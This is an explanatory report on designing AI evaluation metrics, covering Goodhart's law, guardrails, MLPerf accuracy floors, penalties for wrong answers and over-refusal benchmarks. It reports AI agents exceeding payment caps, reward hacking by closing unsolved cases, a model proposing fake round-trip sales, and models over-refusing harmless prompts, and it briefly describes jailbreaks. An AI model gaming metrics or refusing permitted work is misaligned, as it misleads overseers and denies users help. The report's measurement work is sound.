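# Designing metric systems for AI evaluation: primary metrics, counter-metrics, guardrails and scheduled revalidation

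## The parts of a metric system and why one score is not enough

An AI evaluation tests how well a model does a task. Developers use the results to rank models and to decide whether a new version is ready for release. Many evaluations produce a single number, such as the percentage of exam questions answered correctly. Others use a metric system, which adds further measures and rules to this headline number. Some of these reveal or limit what gets worse as the headline number improves, while others check the numbers against real results or set when to test again.

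A metric system has parts beyond the primary metric because that metric rarely measures the goal itself. A telephone company wants its customers to have working phones, but closed complaints are easier to count. Closed complaints are a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the goal, and a model can raise its score on a proxy without serving the goal.

### Five parts in a customer-service example

Suppose a telephone company uses a language model to answer complaints by chat and scores it on the share of cases it closes without human help. That share is the primary metric, the main score the company uses to rank candidate models or decide whether to release one.

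The model might raise the primary metric in bad ways, such as closing a case while the customer still has no signal or giving customers credit until they drop the complaint. The company therefore also counts how many customers return within a week with the same complaint. This count is a counter-metric, a second measure that should get worse if the primary metric goes up in the wrong way.

A guardrail is a fixed limit on a measure, which must hold regardless of the primary metric's value. For example, the company might cap credit at $40 per customer per quarter. (Writing about chatbots often uses "guardrail" to mean a filter that blocks forbidden content, but this report does not.) The same measure can serve as a counter-metric or a guardrail. The return rate is a counter-metric while the company only monitors it, and becomes a guardrail once the company bars any model with a return rate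 above 10% from going live.

All these figures come from the company's own logs. An outcome audit is an independent check of a score against the result it should predict. For example, someone outside the team calls 200 customers with closed cases and asks whether the phone works. A retest trigger is a condition, set in advance, that requires new testing, such as a date, a model update or a two-point rise in the return rate. This new testing is called revalidation, and it can apply to the model or to the measure itself.

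Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, simulated a workplace much like this one. Language models filled five service roles. Each could pay compensation up to its own limit, and a shared cap applied to each customer's total. In 47 of 60 runs, the agents exceeded the cap through payments that each agent was permitted to make. All ten models tested did so at least once. Under stronger performance pressure, the agents paid out more and checked the payment history less often. A customer's case can close normally even when the agents exceed the cap, so a completion score alone would not reveal the overspending.

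After an automated repair of the workflow's controls, the cap held in 20 out of 20 new runs, all on a single model. This is encouraging but modest evidence, because if one run in ten still broke the cap, 20 runs in a row would stay within it about one time in eight. A new audit also found other problems, or signs of them, in 9 of the 20 runs.

### Goodhart's law and its four mechanisms

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure used as a target tends to lose its value as a measure. The economist Charles Goodhart proposed it in 1975. *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) recounts that central banks had tried to control inflation by targeting figures that had a stable relationship to it, and that in most cases the relationship then broke down. Goodhart wrote more generally that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse" once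 someone uses it to control something. The social scientist Donald Campbell had already described a similar problem. According to *Building less-flawed metrics* (Manheim, 2023), Campbell was describing people who exploit the metrics used to judge them, while Goodhart was describing an inference that failed once the rules had changed.

The law matters especially for AI because training adjusts a model to improve a numerical measure. Thomas and Uminsky point out that this measure is the target from the start.

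*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind the collapse and calls the simplest one regressional. In this case, the measure M equals the true goal G plus noise, so selecting for high M selects partly for high G and partly for lucky noise. For example, a developer who tests fifty versions of a support model and ships the top scorer has selected for luck as well as skill. If luck varies as much as skill does, and both follow a bell curve, a version that scores ten points above average is expected to be only five points better than average. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable, but *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls it the easiest to correct, because a developer can discount a high score for the luck it probably contains. An outcome audit on fresh cases shows how large the discount should be.

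Extremal Goodhart occurs when selecting on a measure pushes a system outside the range where anyone has observed the link between that measure and the goal. A support model that cuts its average chat from ten minutes to six may well be more efficient, but one that cuts it to forty seconds is probably leaving people without help. *Embedded Agency* warns that such shifts tend to come with little or no notice. The useful defences are therefore those a company sets up beforehand, namely a guardrail that keeps the system within the tested range and a rule that triggers a retest when a score leaves it.

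In the causal variant, someone intervenes on the measure, or on something connected with it, without advancing the goal. For example, satisfied customers often end a chat with a thank-you, but training the model to elicit thanks would put more thank-yous in the logs without making customers more satisfied. An outcome audit can expose the problem because auditors check with the customers themselves, and a counter-metric helps if eliciting thanks can't affect it.

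The adversarial mechanism requires a second party with its own goals. A model that earns reward for every closed case may learn to mark unsolved cases as closed. This is reward hacking, a form of gaming in which the model itself finds a way to score without doing the task. *CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026) reports a business version from a simulated coffee trade where AI agents run the firms. When both coffee roasters had a revenue target, GPT-6 Astra proposed that the two sell goods back and forth at inflated prices so that each could record the sales as revenue. Claude Sonnet 5.5 refused every such proposal, but other models running the rival roaster often accepted.

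Revenue is easy to inflate in this way because it excludes costs. The benchmark's normal score is net income, and its valuation of leftover stock leaves out prices from pairs of firms that traded in both directions, which removes most of the profit from the scheme. This sort of gaming also varies widely between models. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) reports violation rates from 0.0% to 62.8% across 12 models working under performance targets.

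Counter-metrics are the natural defense against adversarial pressure because a shortcut usually damages something. To identify that damage, Manheim (2020) recommends "pre-gaming" in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, which means imagining how one would cheat on a metric before adopting it. But a counter-metric is also a proxy, and an agent that knows about it can game both metrics at once. Manheim and Garrabrant note that systems with several metrics have similar dynamics to systems with one. An audit that the agent can't influence is therefore important even when every logged metric looks healthy.

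Goodhart's law has a weak form, in which pushing a measure too far is merely useless, and a strong form, in which it harms the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that which form applies depends on the distribution of the gap between the measure and the goal. Harm is more likely when this distribution is long-tailed, meaning that huge discrepancies are rare but not negligible.

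### Weighted sum or limit

A company with two measures still has to make one decision. Let P be the percentage of cases a model solves and H the percentage in which it makes a harmful error. One approach is to compute a composite score, P − wH, where the weight w is the number of points of P needed to offset one point of H. A gain on one measure can then offset a loss on the other. The alternative is to maximise P subject to H ≤ h, where h is a fixed limit.

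| | Solved (P) | Harmful errors (H) | P − 0.5H | P − 2H | Limit of 5% on H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 82 | 6 | 79 | 70 | excluded |
| Model B | 78 | 2 | 77 | 74 | allowed |
| Model A, improved | 95 | 6 | 92 | 83 | excluded |

With a weight of 0.5, model A wins by 79 to 77. With a weight of 2, model B wins by 74 to 70. The two tie at a weight of 1, so the choice of model depends on whether the company sets the weight above or below 1. A 5% limit excludes model A whatever the weight.

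If A's solved share rises to 95% while its harmful errors stay at 6%, A beats B by 83 to 74 at a weight of 2, even though it harms customers at the same rate as before. To keep A out, the company would need a weight above 4.25, and a higher one after the next improvement, whereas the limit on harmful errors would still exclude A without adjustment.

A weighted sum can also miss a good option. Suppose a model C solves 79% of cases with 4% harmful errors. Under the 5% limit, C is the best choice, one point ahead of B. But no weight ranks C first, because C beats B only at weights below 0.5 and beats the original A only at weights above 1.5.

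*Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) makes the general argument in the context of training neural networks, where developers often handle requirements by adding weighted penalties to the objective. It proves the point with a small problem, which is to minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin x at or below some ε smaller than 1. The right answer is x = arcsin ε. A penalty weight below 1 gives x = π/2, which breaks the limit, and a weight above 1 gives x = 0, which satisfies the limit but makes cos x larger than necessary. At exactly 1 these two wrong answers tie, so no weight gives the right one.

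When the problem is convex (roughly, when the trade-off curve has no dents like the one C sits in), a correct weight exists, but finding it can take repeated training. Ramirez and colleagues needed seven training runs to reduce a network to a target of 50% of its parameters, while a method that applies the limit directly can do it in one.

Their objection about accountability applies most directly to evaluation. Lowering a weight relaxes a requirement just as raising a limit does, but it can pass for routine tuning. Outsiders can check a stated limit and see when someone loosens it.

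Limits have drawbacks too. Under a 5% limit, a model gets no credit for improving from 4% to 1%, and a model at 5.1% fails however useful it is. Someone must also justify choosing 5%, and it takes a statistical test to decide whether a measured 4.9% is really below the limit. Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that weights may suit soft preferences better, and that a model can meet a limit on its training data but violate it on new data.

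Industry practice is mixed. *AgentX* (2026), on automated experiments with recommender systems, describes thresholds that send a change to human review, where reviewers can still accept a moderate deterioration in exchange for a large enough gain. Such a threshold is closer to a weight that a reviewer sets case by case, so it is not a guardrail by the definition used here. *Neutral Is Not Free* (2026) proposes an approach that seems more defensible. It reserves strict blocking for non-negotiable measures, such as server error rates, and lets a governance board set explicit weights for trade-offs among the rest.

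### Where the parts come from

Counter-metrics have a long history in management. In *High output management*, Andrew Grove (1983) advised managers to pair their indicators. A manager who watches only inventory levels will tend to push them down until shortages appear, and so should also count shortages. Grove added that the partner of a quantity measure should stress quality (quoted by the Leadership Library). To find a counter-metric, Giff Constable's *Every Critical Metric Needs a Counter Metric* suggests asking which shortcuts would raise the target metric and what people might neglect while pursuing it. Constable suggests one to three counter-metrics per target and warns against adding everything else a team would like to track.

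Guardrail metrics developed in online experiments, or A/B tests, in which a company shows a change to a random group of users and compares them with the rest. *Introduction and Motivation* (Kohavi, Tang and Xu, 2020) recommends judging such tests by an overall evaluation criterion, ideally a single metric, which may be a weighted combination of several. Its example is a 2012 test at Microsoft's search engine Bing, where longer advertisement headlines raised revenue by 12%, worth over $100 million a year in the United States. Revenue alone would have been a poor criterion, since Bing could also raise it by filling the page with advertisements. The test counted as a success because measures of user experience did not fall significantly.

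In *A Dirty Dozen*, Dmitriev, Gupta and colleagues (2017) use guardrail metrics alongside this criterion, with page loading time as the standard example. They expect small slowdowns but generally do not allow large ones. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (2024) draws a parallel with clinical trials, which measure a drug's safety separately from its efficacy. It also notes that companies with an overall criterion seldom include in it everything that should not get worse.

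Thomas and Uminsky brought these concerns together for AI in a 2022 paper in *Patterns*. One of their cases is the waiting-time target for English emergency departments in the 2000s. Some hospitals cancelled operations to free up staff, kept patients queuing in ambulances, or put stretchers in hallways and called them beds. Official figures showed that 90% of patients were seen within four hours, but in a patient survey, which served as an outcome audit, only 69% reported being seen that quickly.

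Their remedy starts with using several metrics without combining them into one score. They would add qualitative accounts, because designers cannot foresee everything that users will experience, and involve the people a system affects in developing the metrics. They support the claim that several metrics are harder to game with management examples, such as a law firm that replaced billable hours with seven criteria for bonuses, but give no figures on whether gaming fell.

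Reporting a slate of metrics also leaves the decision open. If system A leads on one measure and system B on another, somebody still has to supply a weight or a limit. *Measuring the right thing* (Buijsman and Veluwenkamp, 2025) makes the related argument that a developer who reports every available fairness metric has still not justified treating any of them as the right one, and that doing so takes conceptual work that more measurement cannot replace.

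## MLPerf: speed scores that count only above an accuracy floor

MLPerf Inference is a set of standard tests that measure how fast computer systems run trained AI models. The industry group MLCommons runs the tests, and chipmakers, server manufacturers and cloud companies enter their systems. The primary metric in most of the tests is throughput, such as the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) a system produces per second. The guardrails are a minimum accuracy and, in many tests, a limit on response time, and a result counts only if the system meets them.

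Without the accuracy floor, the easiest way to gain speed would be to degrade the model. A model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, typically take 16 or 32 bits each. Quantization rounds them to 8 or even 4 bits, so the chip has less data to move. The rounding errors are often harmless, but they can reduce accuracy. According to *MLPerf Mobile Inference Benchmark* (2020), a rival benchmark called GeekBenchML reported speeds for 8-bit models that kept only 52% of their full-precision accuracy at detecting objects.

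How much accuracy is worth giving up depends on the use. Reddi, Cheng and colleagues (2019), who introduced the tests in *MLPerf Inference Benchmark*, say that losing 1% of accuracy to halve the cost of running a system is prudent for identifying cat photos but risky for detecting pedestrians. They therefore set a separate accuracy floor for each test. They also chose not to publish a summary score across tests, because any weighting of vision against translation would be subjective.

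### The two divisions and the accuracy floor

Submitters choose between two divisions. In the closed division, everyone runs the same model on the same data and must meet the same accuracy target. Submitters may rewrite the software and quantize the model, using a small fixed data set to calibrate the rounding, but they may not retrain or prune the model. The open division allows other models and retraining. It has no accuracy limits, but submitters must report the accuracy they obtained, according to Dell Technologies' account of the rules.

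The closed-division floor is usually 99% of the accuracy of a reference version that runs in a more precise number format. For DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, NVIDIA's 2026 results table gives a reference score of 81.91%, so a submission needs at least 81.09%. Some tests have a second, stricter tier at 99.9%. For image generation, MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results* lists a permitted range on each of two quality measures, so a submission can also fail by scoring too well. An upper limit makes sense if the aim is to confirm that everyone is running the same model.

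These floors partly reflect what engineers can achieve. Reddi and colleagues chose 99% after finding that 8-bit versions could reach it easily without retraining. When the small MobileNet model fell short, they supplied a version better suited to quantization and lowered its floor to 98%. *MLPerf Automotive* (2025), which covers a related suite for cars, reports floors of 99.9% for two vision models. The floor for the language model Llama 3.1 8B is 95% because that model's task is not safety-critical. Reddi and colleagues also drew on advice from users and practitioners, but they do not report measuring how much degradation users would notice.

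### Response-time limits

A system can also raise throughput by making people wait. Chips work most efficiently on large batches of requests, so a server that holds requests back until it has a full batch produces more tokens per second. Language-model tests therefore limit the time to the first token and the average time for each later one. The 99th percentile must meet the limit, meaning that at most 1% of the measurements may exceed it. MLCommons (2026) set these requirements for two tests in version 6.0, with the DeepSeek-R1 accuracy floor carried over from the previous version:

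| Test | Accuracy required | First token | Each later token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B, server | 82.92% on AIME 2024, 74.95% on GPQA-Diamond, 84.68% on LiveCodeBench | 3.0 s | 80 ms |
| GPT-OSS 120B, interactive | same | 2.0 s | 15 ms |
| DeepSeek-R1, server | 81.09% overall | 2.0 s | 80 ms |
| DeepSeek-R1, interactive | same | 1.5 s | 15 ms |

AIME tests mathematics, GPQA-Diamond tests graduate-level science, and LiveCodeBench tests coding. A limit of 80 milliseconds per token is equivalent to 12.5 tokens per second for each user, and a limit of 15 milliseconds to about 67.

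Such limits can change which system looks best. Reddi and colleagues compared throughput in the 2019 results under the server limits with throughput when systems could process everything in any order. The limits reduced throughput by about 3% to 55%, depending on the system and the model.

The percentile rule is less exact for language models than it looks. By Reddi and colleagues' formula, a test needs 262,742 queries to estimate the share of slow responses to within 0.05 percentage points, with 99% confidence. The interactive DeepSeek-R1 test requires at least 4,388 queries. At that minimum, the margin is about 0.4 points, so a system measured at 1% slow responses might have a true rate of 1.4%.

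### Compliance tests, peer review and audits

MLCommons supplies LoadGen, a program that sends requests to the system and times the replies. In accuracy mode, it runs the whole data set through the system and saves the answers for scoring. In performance mode, it measures speed and normally discards the answers, because saving them would slow the system down.

This would let a system give accurate answers in accuracy mode and worse ones when only speed is measured. To detect this, one compliance test saves a random sample of answers during a timed run and compares them with those from accuracy mode. Another checks for caching, in which a system stores an answer and reuses it when the same question returns. It times one run with repeated questions and one without, and a much faster run with repeats indicates caching. Further tests change the random seed that determines the order of requests,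 or use a different data set, to detect software tuned to the official seed or data.

The GPT-OSS test, new in April 2026, was the first MLPerf Inference test to use separate data sets for accuracy and speed, so it needed extra checks. It measures accuracy on hard exam questions and speed on summaries of medical articles. One added check runs the GPQA questions in performance mode and scores the answers. The other requires the average length of the summaries to stay within 10% of the reference, so a system can't gain by cutting them short. *Benchmark Suite Results* for version 5.1 lists a similar rule for Llama 2 70B, whose output must be more than 90% of the reference length of about 294 tokens.

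MLCommons also restricts speculative decoding, in which a small add-on model drafts several tokens and the main model verifies them in one pass. For DeepSeek-R1, submitters must use the official add-on and may not train it further. Otherwise they could raise the speed by increasing the share of drafts that the main model accepts, without improving the system they are selling.

People then check what the tests can't. Submitters upload their code, system descriptions and logs to a shared repository, where others, including direct competitors, can inspect them before publication. Reviewers cannot read the proprietary software that many companies use, but the compliance tests help by examining how a system behaves from the outside. Audits go further. Jiang's *MLPerf-Inference Audit Guidelines*, last updated in 2022, lists steps for the auditor to follow but also lets the auditor examine anything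 "suspicious or interesting". The submitter's responses go into the audit report.

If a closed-division result fails and the submitter can't fix it, MLCommons does not release it as a valid closed result. MLCommons can also change or invalidate results after publication, and it records these changes in a public log.

### A submission that misses by nine answers

Suppose a small chip company enters the DeepSeek-R1 server test. With 8-bit weights, its system produces 30,000 tokens per second and answers 3,581 of the 4,388 questions correctly, or 81.6%. The company then switches to 4-bit weights. Throughput rises to 58,000 tokens per second, response times stay within the limits, and the system passes the caching test. But correct answers fall to 3,550, or 80.9%, which is below the floor of 3,559, so the result is void in the closed division.

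Under a weighted sum, the 4-bit version would win unless the weights counted one point of accuracy for more than a speed gain of about 130%. Under the accuracy floor, the company has to publish the slower result or make the faster version more accurate. It might keep the layers most sensitive to rounding in 8 bits and get 52,000 tokens per second with 3,566 correct answers, which passes. It could also enter the 4-bit version in the open division and report its accuracy there.

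A real result from Qualcomm came about as close in 2022, with a listed accuracy of 37.161 for an 8-bit version of the object detector RetinaNet. The reference score is 37.55, so the usual 99% floor is 37.17. Qualcomm's table marks the accuracy target as not applicable, which suggests an open-division entry.

A language model that samples its answers may score slightly differently on each run, so a margin this narrow can be due to luck. The GPT-OSS test reduces the effect of luck by running each AIME question eight times, each GPQA question five times and each coding question three times.

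### Evidence on gaming

The most detailed public figures on failed results come from the first round, in 2019. Reviewers found about 40 issues in roughly 180 closed-division results, and MLCommons released 166. Some systems missed the accuracy or response-time limits or ran too few queries, and some submitters misread the rules. Automated checkers caught many of these problems, so only about three engineers had to comb through the submissions. Reddi and colleagues don't say whether any of the errors were deliberate, so the figures are good evidence that unreviewed speed claims contain mistakes but much weaker evidence about cheating.

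Submitters can still tune a lot within the rules. Kamra, writing for the software company Red Hat, reports that adjusting the batch size for the speech recognition model Whisper raised throughput by 40%, and that better scheduling added another 12.8%. HardverFokusz.hu's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026) reports that NVIDIA's software improvements produced gains of up to 1.6 times between the two 2026 rounds. These improvements are real, but a customer who runs the same hardware with default settings may not get them. Expert tuning seems to carry over to other companies' machines, since NAND Research's *MLPerf 6.0 Inference* notes that AMD's partners came within 4% of AMD's own results.

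The floor also gives submitters a reason to give up any accuracy above it for more speed. If many do, accuracy scores should cluster just above 99% of the reference. Nobody appears to have published an analysis of this, although the accuracy logs in submissions would allow one.

Much of the remaining risk of distortion comes from how companies present their results. MLCommons released version 6.0 on April 1, 2026. The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* (2026) found the results only partially comparable, because NVIDIA, AMD and Intel used different configurations, models and scenarios and each emphasized its own strengths. In 2025 AMD advertised a 2.7-fold speed-up on Llama 2 70B by comparing a new chip using 4-bit numbers with an older one using 8-bit numbers, so the figure combines the gains from the chip and the number format. AMD had entered the result in the open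 division but wrote that it met all the closed-division requirements. MLCommons' *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* require anyone comparing results to state differences in version, division, scenario and chip count.

### Rounds and the tests they contain

MLCommons publishes results about every six months, and it adds and retires models as it goes. MobileNet appeared in the data-centre tests only in the first version, and the image classifier ResNet-50 was last available in version 4.0. Version 6.0 added GPT-OSS, a video generator, a vision-language model and a new recommendation model. Old tests can stay in use for years, though, and Llama 2 70B, a model from 2023, was still part of the September 2026 round.

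That round, version 6.1, is the latest. Digital Matters' *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026) reports a record 30 participating organizations and two new tests. One times a complete retrieval system, which searches a document collection and has a language model answer from the passages it finds. The other runs a coding agent on a small local machine and tests accuracy and speed separately. In the DeepSeek-R1 test, a cluster of 512 AMD chips had the highest throughput. Total throughput depends on how many chips a company connects, so this result doesn't make AMD's chip the fastest. In November 2026 NVIDIA reported results from the first version of a sister suite, MLPerf Endpoints, which includes agents whose conversation histories grow with each turn.

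### Why the floor works here and what it misses

MLPerf only has to check whether the fast version of DeepSeek-R1 still performs like the original, not whether DeepSeek-R1 is a good model. The original provides a reference score, so any shortfall is easy to compute. Most AI evaluations lack this advantage. The customer-service company in the earlier example, for instance, has no such reference for a well-handled complaint.

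Competitors also have the motive and expertise to find faults in each other's submissions, but their interests don't always conflict. MLCommons' *Congratulations to MLPerf Inference v6.0* (2026) records that employees of NVIDIA, AMD and Dell helped create tests for version 6.0. Companies that all sell low-precision chips might be content with a floor they can all reach easily. Peer review is much better suited to catching rule-breaking than to questioning a rule that benefits all the competitors.

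The original MLPerf rules left input preparation untimed and banned caching, even though real services rely on caching, because no single treatment of either would be fair to every system. MLPerf also omits prices, so any cost-per-token figure comes from a vendor.

The accuracy measure also misses changes that cancel out in the average. In the DeepSeek-R1 test, a quantized model may answer 35 fewer questions correctly than the reference and still pass. It could fail 300 questions that the original answered correctly if it correctly answered 265 that the original missed. A user who depended on those 300 would find the model noticeably worse. Llama 2 70B's score counts words and phrases shared with a reference text, so a summary with one wrong number can score almost as well as a correct one. The GPT-OSS test checks the length of the medical summaries used to measure speed but does not directly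 check whether they are true.

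## Factual questions and safety tests: measuring opposite errors together

MLPerf can compare a fast system with a reference version of the same model. A developer testing whether a model admits ignorance or refuses dangerous requests has no such reference, but the likely errors in each test are opposites. On factual questions, a model that answers too readily states falsehoods, and one that is too cautious withholds facts it knows. On safety tests, too much compliance helps people do harm, and too much caution turns away people with ordinary questions.

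A test that counts only one of two opposite errors can give a useless model a perfect score, because a model can avoid either error completely without any skill. On factual questions, a model that always answers "I don't know" never states a falsehood, and one that always guesses never leaves a question blank. On safety tests, a model that refuses every request never helps anyone build a weapon, and one that accepts every request never turns away a harmless user. The obvious counter-metric for each error is therefore the opposite error.

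### Three grades and a penalty for wrong answers

SimpleQA, which Jason Wei and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2024, consists of 4,326 short factual questions with one undisputed answer each. A grading model marks each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. A correct reply contains the reference answer and nothing that contradicts it. An incorrect reply contradicts the reference answer, even if it hedges. A reply that neither contains the reference answer nor contradicts it, such as "I don't know", counts as not attempted.

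Many tests then report only the percentage correct, which treats a wrong answer and an abstention alike. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, point out that abstaining is never the best policy under this kind of grading, because a guess might earn a point and "I don't know" cannot. They propose subtracting points for wrong answers. A right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a confidence threshold between 0 and 1. If a model's answer has probability p of being right, its expected score from answering is

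p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t).

This is above zero when p(1 − t) is greater than (1 − p)t. Both sides contain the term −pt, and removing it leaves p > t. Answering therefore pays only if the model is more than t confident. A threshold of 50% corresponds to a penalty of 1 point, a threshold of 75% to 3 points, and a threshold of 90% to 9. (The paper gives a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its formula gives 3.)

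Suppose two models, A and B, each face 100 questions:

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy | Score, penalty of 1 | Score, penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50% | 0 | −100 |
| Model B | 40 | 10 | 50 | 40% | 30 | 10 |
| Always abstains | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0% | 0 | 0 |

A has higher accuracy, but B scores higher under either penalty. The two models tie at a penalty of 0.25, which corresponds to a threshold of 20%. This threshold matches A's success rate on its extra guesses if the models have the same factual knowledge and differ only in how often they guess. In that case, A answered the 50 questions that B skipped and got 10 right. Those extra guesses help only a user who would accept an answer with a 20% chance of being right.

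At a penalty of 1, A scores no better than the model in the last row, which never answers, and at 3 it scores much worse. At a penalty above 4, the model that never answers also outscores B, unless B withholds its least certain answers.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post that accompanied the paper, compares two models on SimpleQA. The newer model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, got 22% of the questions right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. An accuracy ranking would put o4-mini slightly ahead, even though it gave almost three times as many wrong answers. With a penalty of 1 per wrong answer, the scores are −4 and −51, so a model that abstained on every question would have beaten both with a score of 0. SimpleQA is a particularly hard test because its designers selected questions on which GPT-4 had made errors.

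SimpleQA also combines the grades into an F-score, the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. This discourages guessing much less than a penalty does. With c correct answers and a attempts on N questions, the F-score is 2c/(N + a). One more attempt, with probability p of being correct, adds 2p to the expected numerator and 1 to the denominator, so it raises the score whenever p is greater than half the current F-score. This threshold can't exceed 50%, and it is lower for weaker models. For gpt-5-thinking-mini, with an F-score of about 0.30, it is only 15%.

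### Putting the penalty in the instructions

Negative marking has long been used in national exams, including India's engineering entrance exam and earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues add two proposals. The more ambitious is to change the tests that developers already care about. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth, WildBench, may still score an honest "I don't know" below a passable answer that contains a falsehood. A developer who trains a model to abstain would therefore gain on a few specialist tests and lose on most of the others. OpenAI also concludes that adding a few separate tests is not enough.

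The other proposal is to state the threshold in the question itself, for example by telling the model the penalty for a mistake and asking it to answer only if it is more than 75% confident. Kalai and colleagues concede that the ideal penalty would reflect the harm done by a wrong answer, which varies too much between uses for a test designer to know. Developers have to guess a hidden penalty, and a model that suits one penalty will be wrong for another. Stating the penalty allows a single model to do best at every threshold by adjusting how often it answers. An auditor can check whether a model does this by asking the same questions at several thresholds and comparing the error rates.

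This is a composite score, but it avoids the main weakness of the weighted sums discussed earlier, which is that their weights often have no clear meaning. Its weight corresponds to a level of confidence that a user can accept or reject.

However, stating a threshold in the prompt could teach a model to be careful only when a penalty is mentioned, and somebody who asks a chatbot about a drug dose will not mention one. Running the test with and without the penalty stated in the prompt would show how much of the caution carries over to ordinary use.

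### AA-Omniscience

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) includes a penalty for wrong answers in the main score of a widely followed test. Artificial Analysis, a testing company, runs the test with questions from six fields, including law, health and software engineering. The net score is the percentage of questions a model gets right minus the percentage it gets wrong, so the penalty is 1 and the implied confidence threshold for answering is 50%. Scores range from −100 to 100, and a model that never answers gets 0.

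At launch in November 2025, only three leading models scored above zero. Grok 4 and GPT-5 tied for the highest accuracy, at 39%, but GPT-5 gave more wrong answers and scored below zero. Artificial Analysis (2025) attributed Anthropic's lead to few hallucinations (confident false answers) and the positions of OpenAI and xAI mainly to accuracy. Soon afterwards, The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that Google's new model had taken the lead with 13 points, and that four of 40 models were above zero, the score a model would get by not answering any questions.

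Scores have risen quickly since then. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the latest version from Artificial Analysis, lists Claude Fable 5.2 first with a net score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%, which implies that about 12% of its answers were wrong. GPT-6 Astra had led the previous version with 44. The change of version can't explain the jump, because the new one dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Contamination does not seem to explain much either, because scores on the published and secret questions were almost identical across 86 models, with a correlation of 0.991 and an average gap of 0.2 points.

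Artificial Analysis also reports a hallucination rate, which is easy to misread. It is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not get right. A model with 80 right answers, 10 wrong ones and 10 abstentions has a hallucination rate of 50%. Another with 20 right, 20 wrong and 60 abstentions has a rate of only 25%, although it gives twice as many wrong answers.

The trivial policy does well on this measure too. In an earlier ranking by Artificial Analysis, the lowest hallucination rate, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that can't have known many of the answers. Strong models can also have low rates. Gemini 4 Carbon, one of the strongest available, now has the lowest at 4%. Fable 5.2 leads on the net score, but its hallucination rate, calculated from its other two figures, is roughly 57%. It still answers wrongly more often than not when it doesn't know something,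 but there are fewer things it doesn't know.

A penalty of 1 is also too lenient for some uses. If a lawyer has to check every citation, one invented case may waste more time than ten correct ones save. For Harvey LAB-AA, a test of legal work, Artificial Analysis uses a guardrail instead. A document with a material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every other criterion.

### Harmful compliance and needless refusal

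Safety tests also involve two opposite errors. The one most people think of is harmful compliance, in which a model helps with a dangerous or abusive request. The other is over-refusal, in which the model turns down a harmless request because it looks dangerous.

XSTest, which Paul Röttger and colleagues published in 2023, was an early attempt to measure the second error. It has 250 safe prompts of ten types, many of which contain an alarming word used innocently. One asks how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a program. Another 200 prompts resemble the safe ones but are unsafe, so a model can't do well on the whole test by answering everything. Llama 2 with Meta's standard instructions fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 22%. GPT-4 refused fewer than a tenth of the safe prompts. A Mistral model without safety instructions answered nearly all the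 safe prompts but also a sizeable share of the unsafe ones.

XSTest had only 250 handwritten prompts, so it was small and easy to train on. OR-Bench, by Justin Cui and colleagues in 2024, used language models to produce prompts in bulk. One model wrote harmful requests and then rewrote them as harmless requests that still sound harmful, and a panel of other models voted on which rewrites were harmless. This produced 80,000 prompts in ten categories, and the team selected about a thousand of them as a harder set. They also added 600 harmful prompts to catch models that answer everything.

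Cui and colleagues ranked 32 models by how often they refused harmful prompts and again by how often they refused harmless ones. The rank correlation was nearly 0.9, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Most of the models that looked safest were therefore refusing more prompts of both kinds. Claude 2.1, for instance, refused almost every prompt in the hard set.

The correlation is strong evidence about the models of 2024, but it doesn't prove that the trade-off is unavoidable. The hard set consists of prompts that several leading models had refused, which biases the results against those models and others trained like them. A panel of models classified the prompts as harmless, so some of the "needless" refusals may have been defensible.

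The measure of harmful compliance also needs checking, since a model can fail to refuse without doing any harm. StrongREJECT, which Alexandra Souly and colleagues published in 2024, grades how useful an answer to a harmful request is to the person asking. A refusal scores 0. Otherwise, a grading model rates the answer from 1 to 5 on both specificity and convincingness, and the sum is rescaled to between 0 and 1. A vague answer rated 2 on both scales scores only 0.25, but would count as a complete failure of the model's safety training in a test that only counts refusals.

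This made many jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round that training, look less effective. Earlier researchers had reported a 43% success rate against GPT-4 by translating requests into Scots Gaelic, but when Souly and colleagues tried the method, the answers were poor. They tested several dozen jailbreaks, and many of those that overcame refusals also made the model less competent. To separate the two effects, they applied the jailbreaks to a model that already refused hardly anything, and its answers got worse. A count of refusals would have overstated the danger of these methods, and a developer relying on it might have made a model more restrictive for little benefit.

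### From refusals to safe completions

In August 2025, OpenAI changed how it trains its models to respond to borderline requests. *From hard refusals to safe-completions* uses the example of someone who asks for the minimum energy needed to ignite a firework. The person might be preparing a holiday display or building a bomb, and the model can't tell which from the question alone. A model trained only to comply or refuse has to guess the person's intention.

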